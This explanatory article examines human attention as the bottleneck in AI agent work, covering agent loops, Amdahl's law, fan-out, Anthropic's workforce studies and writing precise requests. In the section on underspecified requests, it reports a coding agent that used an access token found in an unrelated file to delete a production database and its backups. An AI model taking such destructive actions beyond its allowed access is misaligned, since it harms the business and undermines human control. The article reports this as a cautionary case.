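# Human oversight as the bottleneck in work done by AI agents

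## How the prompter's job changed when chatbots became agents

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal set by a person, taking many steps through software, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. Software companies began using agents in earnest in 2025, and their use has begun to spread to other office work. Human oversight is the work still left to the person, who decides what the agent should achieve, tells it what it cannot find out alone, approves risky steps and checks the result. Agents can do in minutes what takes a person hours, and one person can run many at once. This has raised the question of whether human attention now limits what agents get done more than the models' ability does.

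### Answering and acting

A chatbot responds to messages with text. If an office manager asks one how to find duplicate entries in a spreadsheet, the reply may contain a good formula, but the manager still has to paste it in, check whether it works, and report the error message if it doesn't. The prompter, the person who writes the messages, has to carry out every step. An agent with access to the file can apply the formula, read the error and try another. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the glossary for Claude Code, its coding agent. Chat assistants "only respond with text you must apply yourself", while an agent reads files, runs commands and makes changes as the user watches, redirects it or steps away.

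The same model, a trained system that takes in text and produces text, can be used in a chatbot or an agent. The software around the model, called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness gives the model tools, prompts the user for permission where the settings require it, loads stored notes and runs the loop that links one action to the next. A tool is an action the harness makes available, such as reading a file, and a tool call is the model's request to use one. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces either another call or a final answer.

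Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers, gives a small example of this loop. The user's only message asks an agent to fix the failing tests for a piece of login code. The model calls a tool that runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the code and the tests, edits the code, and runs the tests again. When they pass, it reports the fix in a sentence.

The context window is the working memory of a session. It holds everything the model has to go on at a given step: the person's instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of files and the results of commands. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which may leave out instructions the person gave only in passing. An agent can save space by starting a subagent, a second agent that works on one piece of the job in its own context window and returns a summary.

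Anthropic uses the word "turn" in two ways. In the programmers' guide, a turn is one round trip inside the loop, so the login repair took four turns. In the glossary, a turn runs from the person's message until the agent finishes, however many tool calls that takes, so the repair took one. The longer turn is the useful unit for studying oversight, because the agent can work through it with nobody there.

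*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 Anthropic essay by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand. In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the results of the last one, so the person prompting it sets a goal without knowing what steps it will take.

### One task from request to result

Suppose a firm has 40,000 customer records, and a few thousand customers appear twice because two regional offices once kept separate lists. An operations manager gives an agent access to the database and writes, "Merge the duplicate customer records."

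That sentence leaves much unspecified. The agent first reads the records without changing anything, then proposes to treat two records as duplicates when their email addresses match, keep the newer one, and delete the older one. The manager decides to keep the older record instead, because it contains the contract history, and to have the agent archive the newer one rather than delete it. This is *setting the goal*, and it took two attempts, which is normal.

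The agent next reports 212 pairs with the same company name but different tax numbers, and asks whether each pair is one customer. (Claude Code's harness has a tool for putting questions to the user.) The manager *answers* that they are separate legal entities and should not be merged. The manager has to know the answer or know whom to ask, even though answering questions looks like the lightest part of the job.

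The manager then remembers that the billing department's system still refers to customers by their old record numbers, so every merged record must keep both old numbers. The agent has not asked about this and could not have found it, because it has no access to that system. A colleague of ten years would have known it, but the agent needs it written down, and *supplying context* of this kind is the manager's job.

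*Supervising* an agent consists of *approving* its actions, watching it work and interrupting it. When the agent requests permission to write to the live database, the manager refuses, has it run on a copy, checks the result and then approves the live run. Halfway through that run, the manager sees in the log that the agent is merging the records of a husband and wife who share an email address, and stops it. In Claude Code, the model receives a refusal as the result of its tool call, and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

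After the rule is fixed, the agent finishes and reports 3,400 merges and no errors, but "no errors" means only that the commands ran. The manager *checks* thirty merged records at random and finds two where an old phone number replaced the current one. The manager has the agent trace the cause and restore the right number in every record with the same error, rather than *correcting* only those two, which would take a minute.

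The manager's share of this work might take less than an hour, but it is spread in short pieces across an afternoon. When the agent is waiting for a decision on its plan or for permission to write, it can do nothing until the manager comes back. A person who does this job for one or more agents is called an orchestrator.

### From one prompt to fifty agents

Until 2025 most programmers who used AI worked as in the spreadsheet example, with a chatbot suggesting code and a person pasting it in. According to company figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day (added to the company's shared code) stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

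Early in that climb, engineers typically worked closely with an agent and watched it. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the fullest picture of the period. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 records of internal Claude Code sessions from that February and August. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of it. Respondents may have understood the phrase differently, with some counting only tasks that needed no checking and others including tasks that needed a light check.

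Staff mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or dull. They kept high-level design and decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organization. One engineer recommended Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", and that advice roughly applies to the whole period. When checking took a lot of effort, the gain could disappear. Some staff spent more time on tasks with Claude than without it, because they had to clean up its code or figure out how code they hadn't written worked.

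In the session records, the longest run of tool calls without human intervention rose from an average of 9.8 in February to 21.2 in August, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session, although the tasks had become harder. Anthropic concluded that Claude needed less oversight. That seems right per session, but each engineer did not necessarily send fewer messages in a day, since some already kept several sessions open. Engineers had begun to describe themselves as managers of agents, and one estimated that the work had shifted by 70% or more towards reviewing and revising code. Some also worried that supervision depends on coding skills that fade when Claude does the coding, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision".

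The respondents work for the company that sells the product. Their answers were not anonymous, and many of them had volunteered, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented. The best models available to them, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are well behind those of late 2026, so the delegation figure from August 2025 should not be treated as current.

Engineers were meanwhile trying several agents at once. In *New trend*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely collected early experiences. The programmer Simon Willison had doubted that a second agent could help someone who struggled to review the first one's output, but he found that he could run research and small maintenance tasks alongside his main work without much extra strain. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, had tried parallel agents and cut back, because "it's only so much my mind can review!"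 Gergely had heard of only senior engineers using parallel agents successfully. They may have had a head start because they were used to interruptions and to reviewing other people's work.

By January 2026, some developers were running more agents at once. Osmani (2026) reported in *Your AI coding agents need a manager* that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, ran five sessions locally and another five to ten in a browser. Osmani ran four or five agents in the background on bounded tasks and reviewed their results, while directly steering another three to five where the requirements were unclear or the design mattered. In December, for *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) interviewed Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, Amazon Web Services' agent product. Kam said that a single engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running. That figure is a maximum from someone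 with a product to sell, so it is a poor guide to an average day. It is less informative than Kam's description of the work, much of which now consists of dividing up tasks and writing down team conventions beforehand so that agents don't interfere with each other and can run with few interruptions.

With this many agents, people hand part of the coordination to software, and "orchestrator" now refers to that software. In Anthropic's 2024 essay, an orchestrator is a model that breaks a task into pieces, assigns them to other models and combines the results. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes how one independent developer came to want such a program. Groth had been the only connection between several agents, copying bug reports between conversations and trying to remember which agent was working on which part of the code. From the end of August 2026, Groth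 gave each project one agent that started and coordinated the others but built nothing itself. Colored marks in the list of conversations showed which agents had a change ready for a decision, which needed an answer and which were stuck. A program could take over the copying, but Groth still made the decisions and still names himself as the bottleneck.

Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) uses the term "manager agent", which is a clearer name for the program and leaves "orchestrator" for the person. A manager agent can hand out work, retry what fails and pass along only the decisions that need a human. The orchestrator defines what counts as success and which policies apply. This division appears even in ordinary sessions. According to Osmani's summary of an Anthropic study, people make about 70% of planning decisions and Claude makes about 80% of execution decisions.

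### How capable agents are in late 2026

The strongest agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research organization METR tracks this ability in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* using a 50% horizon, the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. The other half of the attempts also matters to the orchestrator, because somebody has to find out which ones failed.

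Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the number of merged changes then rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September. It also describes how the company moved in five months to its own version control system, the software that stores and tracks every change to its code. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, calls this a four-year project and concludes that current AI is superhumanly fast without being superhumanly intelligent. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic says it produces eight times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024, but admits that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. Willison reported in July 2026 that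 Claude lands 65% of the product engineers' proposed changes on the Claude Code team, but that people still review the critical ones by hand.

Results are weaker on work that is harder to grade. Staff at Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. It also explained that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, give a rosier impression because many include only tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to the test. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch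 sets for its employees. Work that meets most of a standard can be very useful, but someone who knows the standard has to find what is missing.

### Why the evidence comes from software

Programmers adopted agents first, and their work produces a count of every change. Programming also suits agents unusually well because, as Anthropic pointed out in a 2024 essay, automated tests can verify code, and an agent can use the results to improve its next attempt without waiting for a person. The customer database has no such tests, so nothing flags the error when an agent merges a husband's and wife's records into one customer. Tests are limited even in software, where, according to the same essay, human reviewers are still needed to check whether a solution fits the wider system.

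Much of the evidence also comes from AI companies studying their own staff or customers. These companies have the records, but they also have an interest in the results. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic suggests that coding "may be a preview of where knowledge work is headed". That is plausible for setting goals and supplying context, which programmers and operations managers do in much the same way. It is less plausible for checking, because a person has to check the work when no test exists. Figures from software therefore probably understate how much human attention other work will need.

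## What it means for human attention to be the bottleneck

Suppose the operations manager who merged the customer records now has several agents cleaning up supplier and price lists as well. The agents finish 25 batches a day. The manager has to check each batch before the company uses it, and can check ten a day. If the agents worked twice as fast, they would finish 50 batches a day, but the company could still use only ten. A second person who knew the records equally well would raise that to twenty.

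The bottleneck is the one resource that would raise total output if there were more of it and the same amount of everything else. In this office, it is the manager's attention. Attention here means time in which a person can concentrate on an agent's work well enough to decide something about it, and an hour at a desk may contain little of that.

The bottleneck can shift as the office changes. If three people check ten batches each, the company can check 30 a day, but the agents finish only 25. The agents are now the bottleneck, and faster ones would help again. Two resources can also limit output at the same time. For example, an agent that makes fewer mistakes reduces checking time, so a better model can have the same effect as an extra half hour in the manager's day.

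### Delays, idle agents and safeguards

A waiting job is weak evidence of a bottleneck, though people often infer one from it. Suppose an agent stops at six in the evening with a question about two tax numbers, and the manager answers at nine the next morning. That job takes fifteen hours longer, but if plenty of other batches are ready for checking, the manager still releases ten that day and the company loses no output.

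The bottleneck is harder to notice when an agent has permission to guess, because the agent never waits for anyone. Its unchecked batches pile up in a folder and no log records a delay, but the manager's attention limits what the company can use just as much as before.

Idle agents don't show that human attention is the bottleneck either. An office printer is idle for most of the day without the staff being a bottleneck on printing. Idle time matters when the machine is expensive to keep or when somebody needs what it would have produced. A waiting agent costs little, because the model does no computing until the reply arrives.

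Some limits are deliberate. Many companies require two signatures on a large payment, and the second signatory may well be the bottleneck in the accounts department. Without the rule, the department would make more payments, including more fraudulent ones. Whether a check reduces output therefore depends on what counts as output. Dropping the manager's check would increase the number of merged records but might reduce the number merged correctly.

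### Whether people should oversee less

The claim that attention limits output describes how the work goes now. It justifies recommending less oversight only if the extra output is worth more than the mistakes the oversight would have prevented.

Without the manager's check, the company would get 25 batches a day instead of ten. Suppose one batch in fifty contains a mistake that only the check would catch, so that about one gets through every two days. The company should probably drop most of the checking if a typical mistake is a misspelled street name, but it should keep the checks and accept ten batches a day if a typical mistake is a large payment to the wrong supplier. The manager's attention is the bottleneck in both cases, so knowing that isn't enough to decide whether to keep the checks.

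When a manager's attention is the bottleneck, an hour of checking delays other batches of work and costs the company the manager's wages, so there is good reason to ask whether each check is worth it. A company can also relieve the bottleneck without removing any oversight by training a second person to check, having the agents present their results in a way that takes less time to check, or running fewer agents.

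Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) describes the need for humans as either a bottleneck that slows productivity gains or a "force multiplier" that keeps people employed. It can easily be both, because when a person's judgment makes the work of many agents usable, demand for that person's time grows until there isn't enough of it. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human oversight and direction more valuable.

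Anthropic treats oversight as something to preserve. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements for the public to follow, one of which is how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. Anthropic also describes human attention as the bottleneck in its own work. These positions are compatible, but anyone who cites the bottleneck as a reason for less oversight needs evidence about how often agents make serious mistakes and how many of those mistakes people catch.

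### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share among themselves. The rest takes as long as ever, and it soon dominates the total. The rule that now bears Amdahl's name is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that goes into the part being sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. The remaining work, 1 − *p* of the original time, takes as long as before.

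Suppose a job used to take a person ten hours, and agents can now do eight of those hours' worth of work, so that *p* is 0.8. If the agents are ten times as fast as the person, their part takes 48 minutes. The person's part still takes two hours, so the whole job is 3.6 times as fast as before. Agents a hundred times as fast as the person would finish their part in about five minutes, for a speedup of 4.8. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the person's two hours, so with 80% of the work delegated, no improvement in the agents' speed can make the job more than five times as fast.

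At this point, saving human time shortens the job much more than speeding up the agents further. With agents that are only ten times as fast, cutting the person's two hours to one brings the job down to 1.8 hours, a speedup of 5.6. That is less time than the job would take with infinitely fast agents and two hours of the person's work.

Handing over more of the work has a similar effect. If agents can do 90% of the job, the maximum speedup rises from five times to ten times. Better models can make this possible, so progress in models can still matter under Amdahl's law. But the law implies that making agents faster matters less than enabling them to take over work a person still has to do.

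This simple form of the law leaves out the work that delegation creates, which is writing the request and checking the result. If that adds one hour to the person's two, the ceiling falls from five to 3.3. If it adds eight hours, delegating saves no time, however fast the agents are. Something like this happened in 2025, when some Anthropic engineers spent longer on some tasks with Claude than they would have without it.

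Anthropic's economists have applied similar reasoning to whole economies. According to The Decoder, the company originally estimated that broad adoption of AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labor productivity growth. It lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after accounting for tasks at which Claude fails, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after also accounting for tasks that are essential to a job but that AI can't speed up.

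### How many agents one person can keep busy

Amdahl's law deals with one job of a fixed size, but while an agent works on that job, the person can start a second agent on something else, and then a third. Researchers on human control of robots began studying how many machines one person can supervise this way two decades before anyone ran coding agents in parallel.

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out the quantities involved. Neglect time is how long a robot, or in this case an agent, can work usefully before it needs a person again. Interaction time is how long the person needs to take in the agent's state and give it its next instruction. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep busy at once:

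fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes on each instruction and then needs 4 minutes of a person's attention. While it works, the person can attend to three other agents for 4 minutes each. Four agents therefore fill all of the person's time, with 15 four-minute interactions an hour.

Then a new model comes out that does the same work in 3 minutes. Fan-out falls to 3/4 + 1, or 1.75, as each agent is back with its result before the person has finished with the next one. The ceiling is still 15 interactions an hour, since the person needs 4 minutes for each one as before. This table gives the interactions per hour for different numbers of agents:

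| Agents | Each works for 12 minutes | Each works for 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 15 | 15 |

With the new model, someone running a single agent has more than twice as many interactions in an hour, because they previously spent most of that time waiting for the agent. Someone running four agents gets no more output, although they now need only two of them. So whether a person is the bottleneck depends on how many agents they run, even when their skills and the model stay the same.

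Output can still grow at 15 interactions an hour if each interaction starts more work. An agent that can take on a whole report instead of one chapter makes better use of the 4 minutes, unless the report takes proportionately longer to check, which is often the case.

Programmers have arrived at the same idea from experience. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, argues that the person directing the agents is the serial part of the system, the part that can only do one thing at a time. That person can start an agent with a sentence, but then has to find out whether the result is correct and whether it fits with what the other agents changed. Osmani compares this person to the Global Interpreter Lock in the programming language Python. A Python program can contain many threads, which are sequences of instructions that could in principle run side by side, but only the thread that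 holds the lock may run. Likewise, eight agents can produce code at once, but each result waits until the person has time to think about it.

Osmani treats human judgment as the serial share in Amdahl's law, so adding agents doesn't speed it up and only lengthens the queue of unreviewed work. Osmani therefore advises setting the number of agents by how many results one can review properly, which for most people is a small single-digit number, even if the software allows twenty. The argument rests on an analogy and one programmer's experience, but it is convincing for work that needs a person's judgment. Osmani adds that much of the work doesn't, because an agent can often show that the routine part is correct with a test or a screenshot.

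### The cost of switching, and what the model leaves out

The fan-out formula, as given, leaves out the time a person needs to switch from one agent to another. At each switch, the person has to remember what the task was, what the agent had decided and which earlier choices still apply. Osmani estimates that this takes minutes, and finds that the person never fully regains the context.

If switching takes 2 minutes, each 4-minute interaction takes up 6 minutes of the person's time. The ceiling drops from 15 interactions an hour to 10, and the fan-out for the 12-minute agents drops from four to three. Switching has a larger effect with the 3-minute agents. Someone who stays with one of them and never switches gets through 8.6 interactions an hour. Adding a second agent would raise this to 15 if switching took no time, but with 2-minute switches it rises only to 10, which may be too small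 a gain to justify the strain.

Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, puts the personal ceiling at three or four agents in a typical session. The type of task matters more than the number of agents. Supervising two agents on unfamiliar design problems is more tiring than supervising four on well-defined migrations (moving existing code to a new system). A precise brief also raises the ceiling because the agent asks fewer questions, which lengthens neglect time in the formula.

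Osmani also describes a drain on attention that the formula leaves out. When someone runs several agents, part of their mind keeps worrying about the one they haven't looked at for twenty minutes. This uses up attention even though they aren't interacting with it, and Osmani thinks people underestimate it more than anything else about running agents in parallel.

The formula also assumes a perfect timetable, in which each agent finishes just as the person becomes free. If all four of the 12-minute agents finish together, the last one waits another 12 minutes for its turn. And it assumes that the person does nothing else all day, but anyone who has colleagues will have other demands on their time.

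Neglect time is difficult to measure too, because an agent can keep working long after it has stopped being useful. The agent that merged a husband's and wife's records into one customer was busy throughout, but if it went wrong after 5 minutes of a 30-minute run, its neglect time was 5 minutes. Interaction time is no easier to measure, since much of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) ran experiments with simulated robots, measured how long each robot stayed active and how many a person kept active at once, and used the formula to calculate how much effort an interaction must have taken.

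People can shorten interaction time by looking less carefully, so oversight can shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. The number of interactions goes up and the dashboard looks better, but each interaction is less valuable. Osmani describes programmers who accept an agent's code because forming their own opinion would take attention they no longer have. A similar problem is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests as the number of requests grows.

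### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

In October 2026 Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, an attempt to measure this among its own employees. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined automatic records of agent use with personnel records, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages and hiring interviewers' notes, and also interviewed 17 employees. They concluded that human attention had become "the bottleneck for agent output".

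By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, explains how the company counted these hours. Agent hours include the combined time of all subagents and exclude any wait of more than 30 minutes. Human hours are 40 a week for each employee. An engineer whose agent runs ten subagents for an hour therefore adds ten agent hours. The ratio is a good measure of agent activity per person, but it doesn't measure how much the agents got done.

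The figure that attracted most attention comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, which reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions went into waiting for a person's input. The fan-out model shows that waiting can take up this much time whether or not the person is overloaded. Suppose an overloaded person goes from one agent to the next without a break, and each of the four agents works for 3 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. A full round takes 16 minutes, so each agent stands still for 13 of those minutes, or 81% of the time. A single agent that works for 3 minutes also stands still for 80% of the time if its user, who isn't overloaded, takes a phone call and comes back 12 minutes after it stops.

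Agents also wait when people go home. A session left open at six in the evening and resumed at nine the next morning contains fifteen hours of waiting that weren't caused by a shortage of attention. A 30-minute cutoff like the one for agent hours would remove such gaps, but the 80% figure measures something different and may not use the same cutoff. If it includes nights and lunches, it considerably overstates the problem.

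A more basic objection, in Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), is that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company wants working software and signed contracts, and it may get just as much of both from agents that are idle most of the day. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software systems, still accepts that people are the bottleneck at Anthropic.

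The study's estimate of reading time is better evidence for this. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long it would take employees, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein lists the results per person per week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

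Nobody has to read all of the agents' output, since it includes commands and discarded drafts, and an engineer can run a test instead of reading every line. But reading even a tenth of what their agents write would take engineers 42 hours, more than a full working week. For the marketing staff, a tenth would take a little over an hour. So attention is very probably scarce in engineering, while the marketing staff may have enough unless they need to read nearly everything, as someone responsible for a public statement might.

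The interviews support this account of the engineers' work. One employee spoke of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Another compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. When every request looks urgent, the person has to open each one to find out which matters, and that adds to interaction time. In response, some staff have built an agent that sorts the other agents' requests.

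### Meta-work and meetings

Wilmers and colleagues use the term meta-work for managing agents, such as by writing plans for several agents to follow or building a monitor that shows what they are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions between the fall of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The share was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%. According to Park, these numbers come from an automatic classifier that read a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so they are approximate.

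They also refer to sessions rather than hours. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which retells a *Guardian* article, reports that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents. An employee might write a standing instruction in one short session and then spend the afternoon reviewing code in another, so the percentage of sessions could be very different from the percentage of time.

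It isn't clear whether more meta-work is a good sign. An hour spent writing instructions can't be spent checking results, but it may save many hours later. Anthropic's staff evidently expect it to. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that their collection of standing instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 within a year. The share of meta-work could eventually fall again if the instructions save time as expected, but it will keep rising if every new batch of agents needs its own instructions and monitors.

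People also have to divide their attention between agents and colleagues. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the increase is due to the company's growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. Hochstein reports the study's suggestion that engineers now do more strategic work, which requires more talking. Agents that take over the coding may therefore leave their users with less uninterrupted time to supervise them.

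### Output before and after people adopted agents

Anthropic tripled in size in a year and its revenue rose sharply, so its employees might have written more code and closed more sales even without agents. To isolate the effect of agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The researchers used a two-way fixed effects model, which compares each person's output with that person's own earlier output and subtracts whatever changed for everybody in the same month.

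Output rose sharply after adoption. To find out whether the additional code was worse, the researchers compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had added to the same directory in the same month. Engineers deleted or reverted the two at the same rate. This is somewhat reassuring, but bad code doesn't get deleted if nobody notices it, and people notice less when they have more to review.

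The researchers acknowledge that adoption wasn't random. Their method controls for lasting differences between engineers, such as adopters always having been more productive, but not for changes that coincide with adoption. For example, an engineer who starts a large new project may adopt agents the same month because there is so much code to write, and part of the rise would then be due to the project.

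Even if the whole rise came from agents, it would show only that agents increase output, not that human attention is the bottleneck. Engineers without agents were apparently limited by the time it took to write code. Attention may have become the limit afterward, but a direct test would have to vary attention, for example by giving some engineers a second reviewer and others a faster model, and then comparing what each group finished.

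The growth in output is also in tension with the strict definition of a bottleneck. Dominguez reports that commits per engineer (a commit is one saved set of changes to the code) reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. If attention had been the bottleneck all along, and each commit had needed as much of it as before, more agent work could not have produced this increase. Either people had attention to spare for much of that period, or each commit came to need less of it. The second is quite likely, because newer models make fewer mistakes and meta-work takes over some of the supervision. Commits are also an unreliable measure, since an agent can split one change into several commits, and Dominguez trusts this number less than any other in the study.

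Output grew less in jobs that consist largely of dealing with people. Queries per data scientist and contracts per legal employee both rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while deals per salesperson rose to 1.7 times and hires per recruiter to 1.4 times. This fits Amdahl's law, because an agent can't shorten a conversation with a customer or a job candidate. One account executive estimated that Claude had taken over about 20% of their previous tasks. If those tasks used to fill a fifth of the working day, delegating them could raise output by a factor of at most 1.25 under the same law. If that is typical of the sales staff, most of the rise in deals must have other causes, probably including customers who were keen to buy.

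### One company and its own product

The people in this study work for the company that makes the agents. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 study of its engineers that they have early access to new tools and work in a relatively stable field. They are also under unusual pressure to use agents. One employee told Wilmers and colleagues of an "eternal pressure" to move fast and "use Claude for everything". People who use agents for everything will run out of attention sooner than people who start one only when they need it.

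Anthropic also stands to gain from the conclusion. If human attention is what holds agents back, that implies that the agents are good and that disappointed customers should change how they organize work before blaming the product. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, as the company was expected to list its shares soon. A motive doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Anthropic released only summary figures and charts, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the 80% with nights and lunches excluded.

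Three of the same researchers have since studied other companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it. This makes the experience less likely to be unique to Anthropic. But all 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, and companies that tried agents and gave them up might have named a different bottleneck, such as the quality of the agents' work.

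## Setting goals that an agent can act on

How long an agent can work usefully on its own depends largely on the request it starts from. If the request leaves out something important, the agent has to guess or stop and ask, and a wrong guess may go unnoticed until the person checks the result. But a detailed request takes attention to write, so more detail isn't always better.

### What a request can leave out

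Suppose the operations manager asks an agent to "clean up the supplier list". A full request could contain four things, all of which are missing here:

| Part | What it is | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the person wants | Each supplier has one active record | The agent corrects capital letters and leaves the duplicates |
| Constraint | A limit the agent must respect, even when breaking it would help | Bank details stay as they are | The agent merges two records and keeps the wrong account number |
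| Acceptance criterion | A test for "done" | Unpaid invoices add up to the same total as before | The agent stops once its commands run without errors |
| Preference about method | A way of working that the person would like but could give up | Start with the German suppliers | The manager has nothing to check this afternoon |

Constraints and preferences can be worded the same way. "Use the old spreadsheet" is a constraint if the manager would reject a good list in any other format, and a preference if the manager would be displeased but still accept it.

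A request is underspecified when several different results would satisfy it and the person wants only some of them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification similarly, as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviors possible. Every request leaves something open, but a manager's request that doesn't mention the order of the columns is underspecified only if the manager cares about the order.

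Leaving out a goal has a very different effect from leaving out a constraint. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, first with full information and then with one kind of information missing or ambiguous. The test covered every combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full information, agents completed the task in 77% of runs and almost always kept to the rules. Without a clear goal, they completed it in 14%, partly because some stopped to ask a question and the experiment provided no answers. Without the constraints, they completed it in 77.5%, but broke a rule in every one of those completed runs.

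The experiment's design partly explains that last result, because it held agents to rules they hadn't been given and gave them tools that could break those rules. The result shows why a missing constraint is more dangerous than a missing goal, not that agents are careless. When a constraint is missing, the agent still finishes the work, and the work looks fine. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state which operations and data the agent may use before stating the result they want.

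*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a routine job that went badly wrong in April 2026. Jeremy Crane, who runs the car rental platform PocketOS, had a coding agent working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Using an access token it found in an unrelated file, it deleted the company's production database along with the backups. Few people would think to forbid that when asking for routine work, and a written rule would not have limited what the token allowed the agent to do.

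People often leave details out of a request because they don't yet know those details matter. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They compared 203 first questions with the researchers' final versions, written after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained something new. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked the scope, such as a period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference, such as how to compare the options.

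The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three standard tests. The agents' reports met the original need less well, but their citations remained about as accurate, so a reader who checked only the citations would have missed the problem. Omitting preferences did less harm than omitting scope or terminology, so a person short of time can specify preferences last.

Columbia University's DAPLab notes in *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) that users describe what they see on the screen, while agents work from the code. "The button is broken" is clear to someone looking at the button, but several faults in the code could be the cause.

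### Rewriting a vague request

To improve the goal "clean up the supplier list", the manager can start with the reason for the job. Suppose the accounts department paid an invoice twice because the supplier had two records. The goal is then one active record per supplier, and the agent doesn't need to correct misspelled street names. Telling the agent the reason also helps it make choices that the manager hasn't foreseen.

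The manager can find the constraints by imagining how the agent could tidy the list and still cause trouble, such as by deleting old contracts, changing a bank account or emailing 300 suppliers to ask for their details.

The acceptance criteria come next, and they work best as concrete cases. "Merge duplicates correctly" only restates the goal. "Two records with the same tax number become one" is something both the agent and the manager can check. The manager also has to decide what happens to records that fit no rule, such as those without a tax number. Finally, the manager adds a preference and marks it as one, so that the agent can drop it if it gets in the way. The request now reads:

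> Accounts has paid two invoices twice because some suppliers have more than one record. Give each supplier one active record. If records share a tax number, keep the oldest, move unpaid invoices to it and archive the rest. If the tax numbers differ, keep the records separate even if the names match. If a tax number is missing, or matching records have different bank accounts, leave them alone and list them for me. Don't delete anything, change bank details or contact suppliers. The number of records, including archived ones, and the total of unpaid invoices must be the same at the end as at the start. If possible, start with the German suppliers so I can check them this afternoon.

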